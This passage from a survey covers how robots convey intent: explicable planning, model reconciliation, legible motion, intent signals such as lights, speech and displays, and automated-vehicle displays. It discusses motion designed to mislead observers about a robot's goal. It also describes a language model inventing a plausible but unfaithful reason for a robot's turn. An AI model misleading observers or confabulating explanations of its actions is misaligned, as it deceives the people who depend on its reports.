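Legible motion does not help someone who knows the robot's goal but is puzzled by how the robot pursues it. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that can darken a room by adjusting the blinds, switching off the lights or breaking the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest plan, but nobody would expect it.

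A plan is explicable to the extent that it matches the plan a person expects of the robot. Zhang and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the lowest value of

cost of the plan + α × distance between the plan and the expected plan

where α sets how much efficiency the robot gives up in order to match expectations. At zero it always takes its cheapest plan. With a larger α, a delivery robot might creep through a crowded short corridor, even though the long one would be faster, because the nurse expects it to go that way.

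The expected plan exists only in the person's head. Zhang and colleagues avoid having to write it down by asking people to label a robot's actions one at a time. In their example, a rover has to put a resource into storage and observe two locations. When it drives to the nearest resource and loads it, an observer labels these actions "collect" and expects "store" to come next. If the rover then drives towards a location it has to observe, the observer can still label the move "observe". But if it turns back without having observed anything, the observer can't see a purpose and leaves the label blank. The explicability score can be the share of actions that have a label. A statistical model learns from these labelled examples to predict the labels for new plans, and the planner uses the predictions to guide its search.

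The researchers tested this method on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavier than others but looked the same. The plan requiring the least effort sometimes included extra steps to avoid lifting a heavy block, which looked pointless to anyone who did not know about the weights. In the 2015 study, thirteen people watched videos of eight tasks. They could see a purpose in 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% of those in the explicable plans. On average, they rated the comprehensibility of the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 and that of the explicable plans 9.65. The researchers had picked tasks in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the study does not show how often a robot would need such a method. In a simulated rover task, plans that the method made easier to anticipate had up to 12% more steps on average than ordinary ones.

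*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes another way to learn what people expect, which is to train a regression model on plans they have annotated. The model estimates how far a new plan departs from the expected one, and the planner uses that estimate to guide its search.

"Predictable" has different meanings in this literature. Zhang and colleagues call a plan predictable if people can easily tell which subtask comes next, and they compare this to legibility in motion planning. Dragan and colleagues call motion predictable if it matches what people who know the goal expect, which is closer to explicability.

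In the tower experiment, the explicable robot lifted the heavy block, and the people watching never learned that it was heavy. They understood the plan because it fit their mistaken belief about the blocks. In a factory, a robot that did this would spend extra effort every day, when it could explain once that some blocks are heavier. Some mistaken expectations are also impossible to meet. If a trolley completely blocks the short corridor, the robot cannot take the route the nurse expects, whatever the value of α.

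### Correcting the person's beliefs

The robot can also keep its plan and change what the person believes. Chakraborti, Kambhampati, Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). The robot and the person each have a model of the task, which covers the current situation, the robot's goal, and what each action requires, achieves and costs. If the plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in the person's, the robot explains it by correcting the person's model so that the plan is best there too.

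Suppose the nurse's beliefs differ from the delivery robot's data on three points. She believes the short corridor is clear, the lift works and the battery is full. According to the robot's data, a trolley blocks the short corridor, the lift is out of service and the battery is at 40%, which is enough for any route. The short corridor takes one minute, the long corridor takes three, and a route using the lift and the floor below takes four. The robot turns left into the long corridor. Its program can now test corrections to the nurse's beliefs and check which route she would consider best after each one.

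| What the robot tells the nurse | Best route as she now sees it | Does the left turn make sense to her? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Short corridor, 1 minute | No |
| The battery is at 40% | Short corridor, 1 minute | No |
| The lift is out of service | Short corridor, 1 minute | No |
| The short corridor is blocked | Long corridor, 3 minutes | Yes |
| All three facts | Long corridor, 3 minutes | Yes |

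The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore "The short corridor is blocked." It doesn't need to mention the lift, because she would not have expected the robot to take the four-minute route anyway. If that route took only two minutes, she would now expect the robot to use the lift, and the explanation would have to mention both the corridor and the lift.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls an explanation complete if, in the person's corrected model, the plan costs no more than the best possible plan. A follow-up to the original paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), defines four kinds of explanation:

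- A model patch explanation lists every difference between the two models, which in this case means all three facts.
- A plan patch explanation corrects only what the person believes about actions that are in the plan. It could assure the nurse that the battery will last the whole way, but it would not tell her what was wrong with the short corridor.
- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan the best one in her model.
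- A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that still works whatever else she later learns about the robot's model.

An example from the 2017 paper shows why monotonic explanations are needed. A mobile robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, and its tuck action does both. Someone who knows only that the arm has to be tucked will accept the plan "tuck, then drive". If they later learn that the torso must also be down, the plan will seem to lack a step. A monotonic explanation would have mentioned from the start that tucking also lowers the torso.

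Model reconciliation addresses two problems with the explanations of past behaviour described earlier. The nurse does not have to say which alternative she had in mind, because the program works out the plan she expected. It also selects which facts to give her, whereas the behaviour-tree method of Love and colleagues could return dozens of explanations. But the selection rule is crude. It keeps only the facts that change her opinion of the plan, so it would not mention the broken lift even if she were about to take a patient down in it.

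The evidence on how people react comes mainly from simple planning problems. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* cites studies with map displays in which users understood these explanations and thought they were necessary to explain the plans. Researchers can tell participants in such a study exactly what to believe at the start, whereas a nurse on a ward has picked up her beliefs about the corridor and the lift from colleagues, memory and what she saw ten minutes ago.

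### When the robot misjudges its observers

All these methods assume that the robot knows what the observer believes. For legible motion, it needs to know which goals the observer considers possible and which paths look efficient. For an explicable plan, it needs to know which plan the person expects. Model reconciliation requires the most knowledge, because the robot has to know that the nurse thinks the lift is working.

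Persiani and Hellström argue that a plan has to be legible within the observer's model of the robot, which may be wrong. Suppose the laboratory is on the floor below and the visitor does not know that the robot can use lifts. If the robot turns towards the lift lobby, the nurse can conclude that it is going to the laboratory, but the visitor cannot. The robot therefore needs a second-order theory of mind, meaning an estimate of what the observer thinks the robot is trying to do.

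Their method extends the observer model from paths to plans. For each possible goal, a planner finds the most efficient plan overall and the most efficient plan that includes the actions observed so far. The ratio of the second plan's efficiency to the first's is 1 if the actions fit the goal perfectly, and it falls as they fit less well. The robot then looks for a plan whose actions fit its true goal much better than the other possible goals. In benchmark tests, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and in some domains there was little room to make plans more legible.

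To make their method work, Persiani and Hellström assume that every plan the robot makes has exactly one valid description in the observer's model. This rules out the hardest cases, such as an observer who doesn't know that the robot can do something. They suggest that when the models differ too much, the robot may have to explain itself to reconcile them. That helps only if the robot can detect the difference, and an observer who has misunderstood a movement will often give no sign of it.

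One remedy is to plan for several possible observer models at once. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes conformant explanations, which work for every model on a list of candidates. If the robot cannot tell whether the nurse thinks the lift route takes two minutes or four, it can say that the corridor is blocked and the lift is out of service. Some people will hear more than they need. The method still assumes that the right model is on the list, though this is a weaker assumption than knowing which model is right. Learning expectations from labelled examples, as Zhang and colleagues did, requires no list, but it yields something like an average of the labellers' expectations. Both a nurse who has worked beside the robot for a year and a visitor who has never seen one may have expectations far from that average.

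Several people may also be watching at once, each from a different place. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) give each observer a visible region of the floor and score a path only on the part inside it. This can change which path is best. In the earlier illustration, a visitor might step out of a side door when the robot is halfway across the room, watch it cover the next metre, and apply the same formula from that point on. On the straight path, he would give B a probability of about 0.63. On the bowed path, he would give it only about 0.57, because he missed the swing to the right and sees the robot moving left, towards A as well as B. Someone who had watched the bowed path from the start would by then give B a probability of 0.81. So a detour that makes the robot's goal clearer to one person can make it less clear to another, and a robot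 in a busy corridor may have to choose whom to be clear to. Yammanuru and colleagues handle this by giving each observer a weight.

Even an observer who sees everything may not reason as the formula assumes. Goyal and colleagues use a variant that divides all the costs by λ, a number representing inattention. When λ is 1, the probabilities in the earlier illustration are 0.61 for the straight path and 0.76 for the bowed one. When λ is 2, they drop to 0.55 and 0.64. For a completely distracted observer, both are 0.5, so no movement is legible. On this model, inattentive people should benefit less from the same legible motion.

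In the second part of their study, another 45 participants walked the hallway while distracted by listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They reported about twice as much mental demand as the first group (8.6 against 4.1 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly. Their ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly, but they still walked more smoothly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside the one without legibility. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to help distracted people more, but found no evidence that distraction changed its effect in either direction. They suggest that distracted pedestrians may react to movement at the edge of their vision without working out what the robot intends. If so, the observer model predicts the benefit for the wrong reason, and a robot could help people pass it smoothly without accurately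 modelling their beliefs.

Path length may also be the wrong thing to minimise. People expect a robot to keep its distance from a wall or a stranger, even if that makes the route longer. Yammanuru and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues, who learned what the robot should minimise from how people behave around one another, and *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* mentions models trained to predict which goal a human observer will infer. A robot can also revise its estimate during the encounter. In work by Fujioka and colleagues, summarised by Goyal and colleagues, the robot estimates how well the person understands it and adapts its motion accordingly. The adaptive robots in the hallway only adjusted their passing side to where the person was walking, and did not check whether the person had understood the signal. The adaptive-side robot still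 relied on a fixed formula for what a pedestrian would infer from its motion. The success of both robots suggests that responding to the person's movement may be enough for passing in a corridor. It would not be enough for explaining a detour, because the way the nurse walks does not show what she thinks of the lift.

When movement alone can't make a robot's intent clear, the robot can add a light, a text or a spoken announcement. According to Yammanuru and colleagues, Dadvar and colleagues treat people as "noisy sensors" who may miss or misread a signal, and have the robot search for the best combination of movement and explicit messages.

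### Hiding the goal

A planner that can make a goal easy to infer can also make it hard to infer. Yammanuru and colleagues define an illegibility score as 1 minus the legibility score. Zhang and colleagues note that a planner could minimise their measures instead of maximising them, to produce plans that confuse an opponent. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, one setting adjusts the robot's motion from ambiguous (−1) through predictable (0) to legible (1).

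Yammanuru and colleagues summarise three ways a robot can mislead an observer about its goal, drawn from Dragan's work on deceptive motion. The robot can exaggerate its movement towards a decoy, switch at random between the goals it appears to be heading for, or keep all goals equally likely to the observer. In the example with goals A and B, the robot could drive straight up the middle to (0, 3) before turning to B. The observer would still give B a probability of 0.5 three quarters of the way across the room, and the trip would be only 7% longer than the direct path. Swinging through (−1.5, 2) instead would lower the probability of B to 0.24 at that point, but would make the trip 38% longer. In this layout, concealing the goal adds less distance than revealing it with the bowed path, and feigning a different goal adds much more than either. A robot can also stay out of sight, although Yammanuru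 and colleagues find that remaining in view and misleading the observer sometimes works better.

Motion that hides a robot's intent has obvious uses in games and against military adversaries, but it can also protect privacy in civilian settings. In work cited by Yammanuru and colleagues, Yu and colleagues have a robot with a sensitive task choose routes away from crowds and private offices, which protects both the task and the people the robot would otherwise film. A hospital might want the pharmacist, but not everyone in the public corridor, to know where a robot carrying strong painkillers is going. Yammanuru and colleagues handle such mixed audiences by giving each observer a motive between −1 and 1, so that the planner seeks a path that is legible to some and illegible to others.

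The visitor in the corridor does not need to know the robot's destination, but he does need to know which side it will pass him on. The hospital could conceal the destination and make the passing side as clear as possible. A decoy movement close to him would be dangerous because he might step into the robot's path.

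## What a robot's intent is and how it can be announced

A robot's intent includes its destination, which a hospital might hide, and the side on which it will pass a visitor, which the visitor needs to know. Before the robot can announce its intent, someone has to decide which part to announce, to whom and how, and what the robot should do if its plan changes after the announcement.

### Four levels of intent

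A delivery robot on its way to the laboratory has intents at several levels at once.

| Level | What the robot could announce | How long it holds | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next movement | "Turning left" | A few seconds | The visitor coming the other way |
| Current subtask | "I am going to the lift" | A minute or two | A porter who needs the same lift |
| Goal | "I am taking these samples to the laboratory" | The whole delivery | The nurse who sent them |
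| Conditional plan | "If the lift is full, I will wait" | Until the lift arrives | The people in the lift |

Researchers often use "intent" to mean only one of these layers. *Socratic* (2025), which develops an AI coach for teams, defines intent in one of its tasks as a subtask, namely the box that a team member plans to pick up or drop next. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022) allows any number of layers and applies a version with two. Both papers are about human intent, but a robot's intent has the same layers.

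Knowing a robot's intent at one level is not enough to know it at the others. In the hallway experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people were unsure which side the robot would pass on even when it made its destination clear. "Turning left" would be enough for the visitor, but the nurse might wonder whether her samples were still going to the laboratory.

A conditional plan is the hardest kind of intent to convey without words. A robot can lean left before it turns, but no movement shows what it would do if the lift were full. Announcing the plan can still help, because people in a crowded lift need not squeeze together if they know the robot will wait.

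Palinko, Ramirez and colleagues, in *Intention Indication for Human Aware Robot Navigation* (2020), point out that robots do not have intentions as people do. They recommend focusing on signals that people will perceive as intentions, since people see robots as agents. An engineer can usually look up each level of intent in a modular robot's software. This may not be possible with a learned policy, which makes it harder to tell whether the policy's announcements are true.

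### Forecast or commitment

Suppose the robot announces "turning left" and a second later a child runs out of the left-hand corridor. The robot brakes and stays where it is. Was the announcement wrong?

A robot's announcement of what it will do can be treated as a forecast or as a commitment. If the robot then does something else, the forecast was false, but one false forecast is no great fault, and a robot whose forecasts come true 99 times in 100 is doing well. A commitment gives people something to rely on, so the robot should either keep to it or withdraw it openly. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) adopts the American Psychological Association's definition of intent as a prior decision to perform a goal-directed action. A decision is closer to a commitment than to a forecast, because one can predict a movement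 without having decided on it. But decisions can change, and the definition doesn't cover what the robot owes to somebody who has already acted on one.

The visitor has moved to the other side of the corridor because of the announcement. The robot can brake without harming him, but it might harm him if it suddenly swung to the right. So it may be best to treat the announcement as a commitment only to go left if the robot moves off, which leaves it free to stop at any time. Drivers read a car's indicator in roughly this way.

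This reading restricts the planner. Once the left-hand light is flashing, the planner can slow or stop the robot, but it cannot choose a path to the right until the robot has cancelled the signal and people have had time to notice, so the robot will sometimes miss a better route. A signal that only forecasts the robot's path leaves the planner free to change course. But a planner may revise its path several times a second, and a light that followed every revision could flicker from side to side.

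A forecast may be all the nurse needs. "The samples should arrive by ten" helps her even if the robot might be late, as long as it tells her when the estimate changes. The robot can also state an exception in advance by announcing a conditional plan, such as "I will turn left when the way is clear". There is little evidence on how people understand such announcements. None of the experiments described below measured how people react when a robot doesn't do what it announced.

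### Who needs which signal

Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed 77 papers, identified 172 signals in them and built a model of what robots communicate about their motion, how, and to whom. The model has four types of intent:

- Motion intent concerns what the robot is about to do. A robotic forklift, for example, projected its path onto the floor ahead of it. More than half of the signals are of this type.
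- Attention prepares somebody for what follows. One assistive robot gently bumps into its deaf user to notify them of something important.
- State covers the robot's own condition and what it perceives. A display can read "stop" or "moving", or the robot can highlight the objects it has detected, so that a person notices if it has missed one.
- Instruction tells a person what to do so that the robot can carry on, such as pressing the button for a lift.

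The last two are "intent" only in a loose sense. A "stop" display doesn't announce a future movement, and a request to press a button is about what the person should do. Pascher and colleagues include them because people can use them to work out how the robot will move, or because the robot cannot move without help.

The model also sorts signals by the information they carry. Some are tied to a place, such as an outline projected around a detected object or an arrow along the robot's direction of travel. Others are words, symbols or a flashing light, which people have to connect to the place themselves. A signal can appear only when it matters, like an indicator before a turn, or stay visible throughout the task, like a coloured zone around a moving arm. Pascher and colleagues found 114 signals on the robot, 50 on the person (such as in a headset or bracelet) and only 8 in the surroundings,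 such as on a screen next to a workbench.

Finally, there are four roles for the human.

| Role | Relation to the robot's task | Example | Purpose of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborator | Works on the same task at the same time | Takes an object that the robot hands over | To agree on time and place |
| Observer | Supervises and may have to take over | Sees the planned path and stops the robot before it hits something | To show when to step in |
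| Coworker | Has a separate task in the same workspace | Picks objects from a bin that the robot also uses | To keep out of each other's way |
| Bystander | Shares neither the task nor its goal | Meets the robot in a corridor | To choose a safe way past |

A person can change roles during a single delivery. The nurse is a collaborator while she loads the tray and a bystander when she meets the robot on her way to lunch.

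According to Pascher and colleagues, coworkers and bystanders often need an attention signal first because they are busy, observers benefit from knowing the robot's state, and collaborators need all four types. These claims are plausible, but they come more from sorting the literature than from testing the combinations. Pascher and colleagues also note that there is little evidence on when a robot has to attract attention before it can usefully show its motion. Nearly all the papers they reviewed involved one robot and one person, whereas a hospital corridor may contain a nurse, two visitors and a patient in a wheelchair.

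### The channels

Every mobile robot can already signal its intent by moving its body. Legible motion does this by changing the robot's path, but a robot can also gesture before it sets off. Palinko and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a chest of drawers on a wheeled base, built to resemble a hospital delivery robot. Thirty people watched videos in which it approached a junction of two hallways and stopped. In some videos, it turned about 30 degrees towards the hallway it was going to take. In others, it flashed yellow lights like a car's indicators, or ran a pattern of lights around its base and top in the direction of the turn.

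Almost everybody predicted the turn correctly from the gesture, and adding either kind of light made no difference. The car-style indicators also worked fairly well, but the moving pattern did not. When it signalled a right turn, half of the participants expected the robot to go straight on. Palinko and colleagues suggest that people associate rotating lights with heavy machinery, where they mean "take care" rather than "turning". The gesture had an advantage because participants always saw the videos with it after those without it, when they had already had some practice. Of the 30 participants, 29 had a driving licence, which must have helped with the indicators.

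Lights are cheap, and people can see them in a noisy room or from behind the robot, but they have to know what the signals mean. Text and speech need no code, and they can express any of the four levels of intent, including a conditional plan. Text on a display is useful only to people who can see it and read the language. Speech reaches someone who is looking at a phone, but it can also disturb patients who are trying to sleep, and people can't refer back to it.

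A projector on the robot can draw an arrow or a whole path on the floor, where people need the information and several of them can see it at once. Pascher and colleagues describe a study by Hetherington and colleagues in which people found projected arrows easier to understand and more socially acceptable than flashing lights. In another, by Chadalavada and colleagues, people near a robot that projected its intent could choose safer walking paths.

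Augmented reality can show more than a floor projection because it adds images to the wearer's view of the room. A worker with a headset can see the path a robot arm will follow through the air, drawn as a row of small spheres. In work by Tsamis and colleagues that the review summarises, such a display improved performance on the joint task and reduced the robot's idle time. But only people with headsets can see the path, so this approach is more practical for factory staff than for hospital visitors. A simpler wearable is a bracelet that vibrates when the robot starts to move out of the way. Che and colleagues found that it conveyed the robot's intent better than legible motion alone.

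These findings date from 2023 or earlier, and most come from studies that tested one or two channels on a single robot. The findings are hard to compare because a projection on a forklift and a light on a robot arm differ in much more than the channel.

### Deciding what to say, and when

A robot that can speak must decide what to say and when. If it announced every movement, people would soon stop listening. Gong and Zhang (2018), in *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a way to use the robot's plan to make both decisions. Their method builds on the idea, described earlier, that people understand a plan to the extent that they can attach a purpose to each action.

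Suppose the delivery robot collects samples on the ward and has to pick up medicines from the pharmacy before going to the laboratory. The nurse labels the first actions "collect samples" and expects "deliver samples" to come next. When the robot drives past the laboratory, she doesn't know why and has no label for what it is doing. If it had said "I am collecting medicines first" as it left the ward, she could have labelled the detour.

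The method finds such a sentence in three steps:

1. From examples of how people label robot actions, the program learns a statistical model that predicts the labels for a new plan. The model, a skip-chain conditional random field, estimates all the labels together. Its "skips" link actions that are far apart in the plan, so it can take account of the fact that loading a tray on the ward makes sense of unloading it ten minutes later.
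2. The program tries out possible announcements. Announcing a purpose at a certain point amounts to fixing the label of an action there, because the person no longer has to guess it.
3. For each candidate, the program calculates how likely the person is to find a label for all the remaining actions. It picks the candidate with the highest probability, which gives both the content and the timing of the sentence.

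A robot that announces its intent can keep its best plan, whereas an explicable robot would have to choose a plan closer to what the nurse expects. The nurse also doesn't have to revise what she knows about the lift or the corridor, which model reconciliation would require. In the 2018 evaluation, online workers judged a robot's behaviour in an artificial task with and without the announcements. Gong and Zhang report that the announcements made the behaviour more explainable.

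One weakness is that the program maximises the chance that a person can find some label for an action, whether or not that label is right. The nurse might hear "I am collecting medicines first", wrongly conclude that the medicines are for her ward, and not notice the mistake until they fail to arrive.

### Five ways to announce the same movement

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several channels for communicating intent on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They filmed 78 clips of about ten seconds each, in which the robot met a pedestrian at a crossing, turned, passed somebody or started to move. Within each situation, the robot followed the same path and only its signals varied. Each of the 210 participants, recruited online, watched ten clips. After each clip, they chose what they thought the robot would do next from six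 options: turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay where it was, or something else. They also rated their confidence and how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

| Signal | Example | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The robot follows its path | About 14% |
| Body motion | It leans left before a left turn, or crouches to give way | About 44% |
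| Lights | The left-hand light comes on | About 58% |
| Speech | A voice says "turning left" | About 82% |
| Text | A display reads "TURNING LEFT" | About 88% |

Every kind of signal did significantly better than none. Participants who saw no signal did no better than chance, which is about 17% with six options. They did not seem to realise this, as their confidence averaged 4.7 out of 7. Body motion tripled the share of correct answers but lowered confidence to about 4.2, because people noticed that the lean or the crouch meant something without being sure what. Body motion is probably still safer than no signal for a visitor in a corridor, who would be less confident but right more often.

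Text and speech each raised confidence above 5.5, and combining two of the three explicit channels (lights, text and speech) raised it to about 6.1. However, combining matching signals did not make predictions more accurate than text or speech alone. Cohen and colleagues also tested contradictory signals, for example by displaying that the robot would turn right while its body turned left. These produced less confidence than matching signals, but no less than having no signal. Average trust was about 4.5 without signals and just over 5 with text or speech, but differences in trust were not statistically significant.

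The test design partly explains the advantage of text and speech. The phrase "turning left" is almost word for word one of the answers, so a participant could pick the right option without thinking about the robot, whereas a lean to the left has to be interpreted. The researchers also mounted an enlarged display on the robot to make it easy to see in the clips. They had not optimised the body movements for clarity, and they tested only one robot.

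The study's biggest limitation is that participants watched videos online. They looked straight at the robot, with no background noise and nothing else to do, and they did not have to get out of its way. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make explicit signals look more effective than they would be in person. It probably also hides the main benefit of combining channels, because everyone could both see the display and hear the voice, so the second channel had little to add. In a hospital, a porter walking ahead of the robot might only hear the voice, and a patient who is hard of hearing might only see the display.

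In the study with Spot, lights did better than body motion, while in the 2020 study by Palinko and colleagues the turning gesture did best. One reason may be that this gesture pointed the robot towards the corridor it was going to take, although the robot then stopped before making the actual turn. Spot's movements included bows and crouches, and people had to guess what these meant.

### From the screen to a museum

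Schreiter and colleagues tested two ways for a wheeled robot to communicate. In one, it used only a strip of lights on its base. In the other, the small humanoid Nao rode on top and spoke, turned its head and gestured. To announce a left turn, the base swept a yellow light along the strip, or Nao looked left, pointed left and said "Turning left". The robot also had signals for being idle, seeking attention, having an error and being blocked by an obstacle. The analysis covers 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich who saw the robot in person while an experimenter controlled it remotely.

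| Message | Understood from Nao's speech and gestures | Understood from the lights |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 77% | 33% |
| Wants attention | 85% | 39% |
| Error | 91% | 77% |

On average, 65% of answers were correct online but only 35% in the museum, and accuracy fell more for the lights than for Nao. This is a good reason to expect lower figures in a real corridor than those of Cohen and colleagues. The museum was in some ways an easy setting, because screens and room dividers shut out distractions and a sound marked the start and end of each message. However, visitors watched in groups of up to 30, not all from a good angle, and they were different people from those in the online survey. The gap therefore does not measure the effect of the robot's physical presence alone.

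Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights and Nao are equally effective for simple states such as errors, although their own test found a significant difference in Nao's favour. Lights did come much closer to speech and gesture for errors than for turns. Red already means trouble to most people. A yellow light running along a strip has no such fixed meaning, and it looks more like the moving pattern that participants misread in 2020 than like the indicators they understood. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that signals borrowed from cars may be less clear away from the road, but part of the problem could be that this signal did not closely resemble a car's.

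Nao spoke, looked and pointed at the same time, so the main comparison cannot show which of these helped. In the scenario where the robot was stuck behind an obstacle, the researchers also tested Nao without speech. The share of people who recognised an error was 54% with speech, 28% without speech and 77% with the red light. But Nao had asked people to clear the way, so anyone who answered that it "tried to get attention" had understood it reasonably well.

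Adding a channel can make a message harder to understand. In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026) tested a robot cat designed for older people who live alone. It purrs and meows, and wears a collar with lights and a small display. In an online experiment, 315 people over 65 saw the cat in nine situations and wrote down what they thought it was trying to communicate. All of them saw the lights, but one group also got pictures and sounds, another only pictures, and a third only sounds.

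The median share of correct interpretations across the nine situations was 62% with both pictures and sounds, 70% with pictures alone and 41% with sounds alone. For a reminder to take medicine, 85% understood a picture of pills alone, but only 62% did when the cat also meowed, perhaps because a meow suggests that a cat wants something for itself. Sounds worked well when the cat responded to the person. When participants imagined stroking the cat, 88% understood its purring even without a picture. Participants did better when they went through the situations a second time, although nobody had told them the right answers.

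The cat's messages were reminders, requests and reactions, not announcements of where it was about to go, so the percentages do not apply to a delivery robot. The way the researchers asked is still relevant to the other studies, because these participants had to come up with the meaning themselves before they saw any options, as the visitor in the corridor would. Cohen and colleagues, and Schreiter and colleagues, gave people a list to choose from.

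### Displays on automated vehicles

Engineers face the same problem with self-driving cars. A human driver can wave a pedestrian across or at least make eye contact. An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a display, light or projection on the outside of a vehicle, meant to replace these signals. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications on the subject. It found growing agreement that eHMIs should use simple visual cues to clarify what the vehicle intends, but no agreement on whether vehicles need them.

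One objection to external displays is that pedestrians mostly watch how the vehicle moves. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research finding that people decide whether to cross mainly from a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion. It also cites Moore and colleagues, who argue that the driver's absence removes no social interaction that a display would need to replace. Tran and colleagues report that in early trials with concealed drivers, pedestrians largely relied on the same cues when the car appeared to have no driver.

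In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) accept that people rely mainly on movement, but argue for displays because movement can be ambiguous. A car that slows down may be giving way or just approaching carefully. The researchers tested a band of light around the car that pulsed when it was going to yield. In virtual reality, 40 people met cars with and without the light as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. In all three roles, they felt safer, trusted the cars more, found the system more useful and reported less mental effort with the light. These benefits held when other people were in the scene or a cyclist crossed the participant's path.

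The study tested the situation in which a display should help most, and the car always yielded when the light came on. Its results are therefore compatible with the view that pedestrians can do without displays most of the time. Virtual reality may also make displays seem more effective than they are. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier review by Rouchitsas and Alm, which reported that simulations tend to give clear positive results, while tests with physical prototypes and concealed drivers give more mixed ones. They had considered combining the results statistically but found the measures and settings too different. There is fairly good evidence that people like a light that confirms a car is yielding, but much weaker evidence that it makes real crossings safer.

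The objection is weaker for a robot in a hospital. A car approaching a crossing can do little except slow down or keep going, and its speed is a good indication of which it will do. A robot that has stopped at a junction might go left, right or straight on, or wait, and its movement gives no clue until it sets off. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, people who could rely only on Spot's ordinary movement did no better than chance.

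Companies have begun to use external signals while the debate continues. Tran and colleagues report that Waymo has tried out a display in a dome on the roof of its cars, and that Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that mark a car as driving itself. In the terms of Pascher and colleagues, the turquoise lights announce a state. They don't show a pedestrian whether the car will stop. Most publicly documented automated vehicles in China appear to have no dedicated display.

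Displays can also lead people to rely on them too much. Colley and colleagues chose a pulsing band partly because it conveys that the car will yield without seeming to tell the pedestrian to cross. In their pedestrian test, the automated car in the near lane stopped while human drivers in the far lane kept going. The light reliably announced what the automated car would do, but a pedestrian who took it to mean that the road was clear would have walked into the path of the other cars.

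## Whether a robot's stated reasons and intentions are true

In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, the researchers programmed the car to yield whenever its light came on. A sentence from a language model has no such built-in link to what a robot does. Suppose the nurse asks the delivery robot why it turned left, and it answers, "I avoided the corridor because it was crowded." She finds this believable. But according to its logs, the robot detected nobody in the short corridor. Staff had marked the corridor as closed, so the route planner never considered it. A language model wrote the answer, and crowding is a plausible reason for a hospital robot to avoid a corridor.

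### Faithful, plausible and accurate

A robot's stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the behaviour, and a stated intent is faithful if it matches what is set to produce the next behaviour. A statement is plausible if people find it convincing. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness, and that establishing faithfulness requires an intervention, which means changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

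A faithful statement can still be wrong about the world, as in the earlier example where the robot mistook a reflection for a trolley. An unfaithful statement that happens to be accurate is harder to detect. Suppose the robot says it turned left because the short corridor was full of visitors. The corridor was full that morning, but the robot turned only because of the closure. The nurse can see the crowd and conclude that the robot told her the truth. She will then expect it to go straight on once the visitors have left, but it will still turn left because of the closure.

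### Where a statement can come from

How far she can rely on an answer depends on what the robot's software used to produce it.

| Source of the statement | What ties it to the behaviour | How the tie can break |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit plan | The same plan steers the robot | The planner replaces the plan, or the controller fails to carry it out |
| Logs read by a language model | The robot's modules wrote the entries as they ran | Nobody logged the cause, the search misses it, or the language model adds something |
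| A separate explainer | Tests of how well it reproduces the robot's choices | It only approximates the robot and may be wrong about this case |
| Text that a VLA writes before it acts | The text is one of the inputs to the action | The network ignores the text, or reacts to it in a way that has nothing to do with its meaning |

An explicit plan gives the best guarantee that a robot's stated intent is true. If the planned path enters the left corridor, "I am going to turn left" accurately describes the plan. A stated reason, such as a closed corridor, is less certain, because the path alone does not show why the planner chose it. The program can test the reason by removing the closure from the map, running the planner again and checking whether the route changes.

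Separate explainers, such as LIME and the policy summaries described earlier, play no part in choosing the robot's actions, so they can be wrong even when the robot works perfectly. Engineers can check an explainer by using it to predict the robot's choices in new situations. The causal graph for behaviour trees is less likely to be wrong, since the program derives much of it from the same tree that controls the robot.

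### Looking up the reason in the logs

A language model can turn log entries into an answer that a nurse understands, provided it gets the right entries. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, describe a method by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues that works as follows:

1. The system collects the execution logs of a robot module in a vector database, which stores each entry together with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
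2. When somebody asks a question, the system retrieves the entries that seem most relevant to it.
3. A language model receives the question with those entries and summarises them in an answer.

An explanation based on a robot's logs is reliable only if the search finds the relevant entries. When the nurse asks why the robot turned left, the entry that explains it may read "map layer 3 updated" and mention neither a turn nor a corridor. If the search misses that entry, the language model gets a few lines about wheel speeds and may invent a plausible reason, such as crowding. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without the relevant data may confabulate, and they collected users' questions partly to find out what robots need to log.

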